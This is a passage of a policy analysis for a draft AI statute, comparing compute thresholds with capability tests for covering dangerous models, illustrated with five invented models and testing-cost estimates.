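> 7. Rebuttal. A developer may have an accredited laboratory repeat a full test with 2,000 new tasks. A score of 38% or less counts as below the limit once the agency accepts it.
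> 8. Updates. The agency reviews the tests and numbers every year and may raise or lower any of them after public comment. It publishes the results of the old and new tests on the same stored models.

| Capability | What the model has to do in the full test |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Take control of machines in 200 simulated, defended networks |
| Biological guidance | Solve 200 laboratory problems of the kind that stop novices |
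| Biological design | Complete 200 design tasks on harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms |

The table leaves out AI research, because its pace depends on a whole company and fits better in a rule about developers.

### Counting first, testing second

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, also uses a simple count to determine who must do expensive tests. Each company adds up the tonnes of a substance it makes or imports in a year. reachonline.eu's *Article 12* lists the bands, which begin at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and the information each one requires. HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, explains that the requirements are cumulative and that companies need a chemical safety report only at 10 tonnes or more. A company that reaches the next band must immediately tell the European Chemicals Agency, ECHA, what further information the company needs.

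Tonnage doesn't measure how poisonous a substance is, and REACH partly corrects for this. An older version of Article 12 let companies skip many of the basic tests on long-established substances in the lowest tonnage band, unless they met certain warning criteria. ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) adds that a company must submit all the relevant information it has, even if the substance's band doesn't require it. The last sentence of paragraph 1 copies that rule. Without it, a developer who learned that a tiny model was dangerous could keep that information to itself.

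Medical device law sorts products mainly by intended use, so a heart valve needs far more evidence than a bandage. Sorting by intended use wouldn't work for a general-purpose model, which can do many things its developer never intended.

The closest AI precedent is the EU's presumption at 10^25 operations, which was still in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* as of July 2026. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* adds that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. Compute no longer predicts them that well, so under the draft definition a model that reaches 10^25 operations is tested but does not automatically take on the duties of a covered model.

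This partly answers an objection from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks complained that Anthropic's leaked bill, which also uses a 10^25 threshold, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Under the draft, a startup above that threshold whose models score low would only have to pay for the tests.

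The simplest filter would be "more than 10^26 operations", but it would miss efficient and distilled models. IT之家 reports that McCandlish blamed reliance on that number for leaving the Hugging Face break-in unregulated. SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident seems a more likely cause.

Adding developer size doesn't fix this kind of filter. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, has three tiers of developer. The large tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, and the very large tier at $5 billion and $10 billion. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that each tier carries all the duties of those below it, much like the bands in REACH. But every tier also requires a model above 10^26 operations, so a company could spend $10 billion on AI and have none of these duties if it kept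 each model just under that number.

The draft's floor of 10^22 operations is low. At the protein experiment's price for computing, it exempts anyone who spent less than about $33,000 on training. Without a floor, students would have to test the models they train for homework. Models above the floor take the short test, which has 50 tasks per capability, and must complete at least 10 of them to reach 20%. A model with a true success rate of 34% would complete fewer than 10 about 1% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% would complete 10 or more about 2% of the time. Pretraining loss would cost even less to measure, but it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, as Kaplan pointed out.

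### Limits, margins and dates

Paragraph 2 sets a separate limit for each of the three tests. A single limit on their average would make the paragraph shorter, but the law would then miss a model that scored 61% on cyberattacks, 24% on biological guidance and 8% on biological design. That model is capable at cyberattacks, but its average is only 31%.

If the statute specified the test method only as "standard cybersecurity tests", developers would choose the easiest ones. Naming a particular benchmark would prevent that, but its questions would end up in training data, and the law would then cover some models that had only memorized the answers.

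The 34% in paragraph 4 is the 50% limit minus six points for chance variation in scores and ten for better elicitation. A flat rule of "50% or more" is easier to read, but it would miss some models just above the limit even with perfect elicitation. But the draft would usually cover a model that could never do better than 40%, because that model would still score above 34% about 95% of the time.

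Paragraph 5 could require testing "before release", but that would allow internal use of untested models. Requiring it "before any use" would rule out ordinary work on unfinished checkpoints.

### Changes, rebuttals and updates

Legislators have found it hard to define which changes matter. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a developer deploys its model, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature, that makes a risk assessment necessary. This is nearly circular, because a developer would consult the definition to find out whether a change makes an assessment necessary. The bill gives a Commerce Department official 180 days to write criteria.

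The simplest wording for paragraph 6, "any modification", would cover every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to change its writing style. The European limit of one third of the original compute would miss a small fine-tune on virology papers. The draft relies on the subject of the training instead. This leaves some cases unclear, and the agency would have to explain whether a teacher who trains a model on biology textbooks must test it. The 12-point trigger for updates is larger than the eight points that suit a comparison between two 200-task tests, because a 50-task result is noisier.

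Without paragraph 7, a model that scored 36% would stay covered even if a better test could clear it. The draft goes further than the EU's right of rebuttal by stating the score that decides whether a model is covered.

The easiest way to handle updates is to let only the legislature change the numbers. A 2025 bill in Congress came close to this. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition to replace the bill's 10^26 threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. California's legislators considered letting the attorney general adjust SB 53's definitions by regulation but then removed that power, according to a California Assembly analysis.

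The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. The department must take better algorithms into account and aim to include the models that present catastrophic risk. If better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous, the department would have to lower the threshold to include those models, which the Act doesn't allow.

SB 53 creates a different obstacle. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the law's definitions by January 1, 2027. The Legislature told it to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does better than a capability test on all three, although outsiders have verified little so far. If the department gave these criteria the most weight, it would probably keep the operation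 count, regardless of what the count missed.

### Five invented models

The figures for the five models below are invented, including each model's "best result", the highest score anyone could get from it with the tools and training described.

| Model | Training operations | Highest score in the developer's tests | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | 2 × 10^26 | 36%, cyberattack | 42% |
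| Distilled model | 3.6 × 10^23 | 61%, cyberattack | 66% |
| Small biology model | 4.2 × 10^22 | 58%, biological design | 63% |
| Tested model in a stronger scaffold | 6 × 10^25 | 33%, cyberattack, without the scaffold | 57% |
| Open-weight model that a third party fine-tuned | 3 × 10^25 | 33%, biological guidance, before release | 55% |

A law should therefore cover all of them except the large general model. In the next table, the pure capability rule uses the same three tests with a flat limit of 50%. It has no filter, so every developer tests every model once before release.

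| Model | 10^26 compute rule | Pure capability rule | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | Covered, wrongly | Not covered | Covered until the rebuttal succeeds |
| Distilled model | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Small biology model | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Tested model in a stronger scaffold | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model | Missed | Missed | Covered on paper, probably missed in practice |
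| Errors | 1 wrong inclusion, 4 omissions | 2 omissions | 1 temporary inclusion, 1 probable omission |

The rebuttal is meant for cases like the large general model. The model's 36% score is too high to clear it, so the draft covers it at first. If 36% is also its true rate under the standard method, it has about a 97% chance of scoring 38% or less on 2,000 new tasks. Its developer would have to meet the extra duties until the laboratory finished and the agency accepted the result.

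A company of 25 people trained the distilled model, which has 30 billion active parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, many of them generated by a stronger model. Its result on the short test is enough to require a full test. According to the California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 covered some foundation models below the compute threshold, but amendments removed that coverage. Under the European guidelines, a smaller variant counts as general-purpose if the larger model it came from did, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). But that status brings only the lighter European duties, so inheriting it wouldn't put the distilled model in the systemic-risk class.

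The biology model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of genetic and protein sequences. California's SB 53 wouldn't cover it even with a lower compute threshold, because the law applies only to general-purpose foundation models. The pure capability rule and the draft cover it only because someone thought to include biological design in the table.

In the scaffold case, the developer tested its model honestly with 10 million tokens per task. A security company then licensed the model and sold it with better tools and 100 million tokens. If the extra tokens helped as much as in the best result on the UK institute's cyber range, the score would rise from 33% to about 52%, not counting any gain from the tools. This comparison is rough because the institute counted steps in an attack. Under the draft, the security company must repeat the test because its product exceeds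 the tested limits. The agency can check this fairly easily, since the company advertises what it sells.

The open-weight model's developer fine-tuned a copy on biology before release, as paragraph 5 requires, and it scored 33%. Someone with better virology papers later fine-tuned the model using 1.8 × 10^20 operations, and it scored 55%. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have covered some fine-tuned models, but its threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California Assembly analysis, or about 170,000 times as many. SB 53 wouldn't cover the fine-tuner even if the original model had passed 10^26 operations, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer has used or intends to use.

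The count of errors makes the compute rule look worse than it is. All five models are hard cases, and four were designed around the weaknesses of compute as a measure. All three rules would cover an ordinary frontier model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and scored 80% on every test. The compute rule would also exempt thousands of harmless small models without testing, while the pure capability rule would require a full set of tests for each.

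### What a small developer would pay

Nobody has published a reliable price for tests like these, so the estimate below assumes that staff cost $150 an hour, tokens from a small model cost $0.50 per million, and each task uses 10 million tokens. It also assumes that grading takes 11 minutes a task, the time human experts needed on the tool-use benchmarks.

| For one capability | Short test, 50 tasks | Full test, 200 tasks |
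|---|---|---|
| Grading | 9 hours | 37 hours |
| Setup and elicitation | 8 hours | 80 hours |
| Staff | $2,550 | $17,550 |
| Computing | $250 | $1,000 |
| Total | $2,800 | $18,550 |

The company with the distilled model would run three short tests and two full ones, because its model also scored above 20% on biological guidance. The tests would cost about $45,500, or 4% of the $1.2 million the company would have spent on training at the protein experiment's rate. The biology laboratory would need only the design tests, because its model can't process the other tasks. Those would cost about $21,000, but that is 15% of the laboratory's training cost.

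Testing updates could cost more than the first round of tests. A developer that changed its model every month would spend about $100,000 a year on short tests alone. Automatic grading would reduce this cost but produce more wrong verdicts. It might be better to let developers whose models are far below every limit test several updates together.

A rebuttal would cost a small developer roughly $65,000 for grading and computing, plus the laboratory's fee. That is a minor expense for the owner of the large general model, but a small company might accept unnecessary duties because it couldn't afford to prove that its model was below the limit. The agency could pay for the longer test when the developer is small and the first score is close to 34%.

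These figures also assume that a company can hire the experts. Few people can elicit dangerous biology from a model, and they may not be available for $150 an hour.

### Verdicts that depend on the invented numbers

The verdict on the distilled model is the least likely to change. The draft would still cover the model if its score fell by 20 points, and its compute would remain below 10^26 even if it rose a hundredfold.

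The biology model is much closer to the floor. With 1 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, it would have taken 6 × 10^21 operations to train and would not have needed the short test. The largest model in the protein experiment would not have needed it either. In both cases, the draft would depend on the developer reporting what it knew. Lowering the floor to 10^21 operations would cover both models, but would also require short tests from people who had spent about $3,300 on training.

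A score a few points higher or lower would change the outcome for the large general model. At 34% it would never have been covered, and at 40% its rebuttal would probably have failed, although its best result might still be under 50%. If its training had taken 9 × 10^25 operations, the compute rule would have correctly excluded it. The compute rule would also have covered the model in the scaffold case at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but the duties would have fallen on the original developer, not the company that made the model dangerous. The pure capability rule might have covered that model too if the first test had used 100 million tokens.

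The draft works worst for the fine-tuned open-weight model, and choosing a different score wouldn't fix that. Paragraph 6 requires whoever fine-tuned the model to test it, but a person who wants a dangerous model won't do so, and the agency can't know that the copy exists. A stricter limit before release would help only if the original developer could guess how good other people's fine-tuning data would be. Legislators could instead require the websites that host models to test every upload. At $8,400 for three short tests, a site with a million models would have to pay $8.4 billion, so it would have to test only suspicious uploads. The fine-tuner could then avoid testing by describing the model as a cooking assistant, or by never uploading it.
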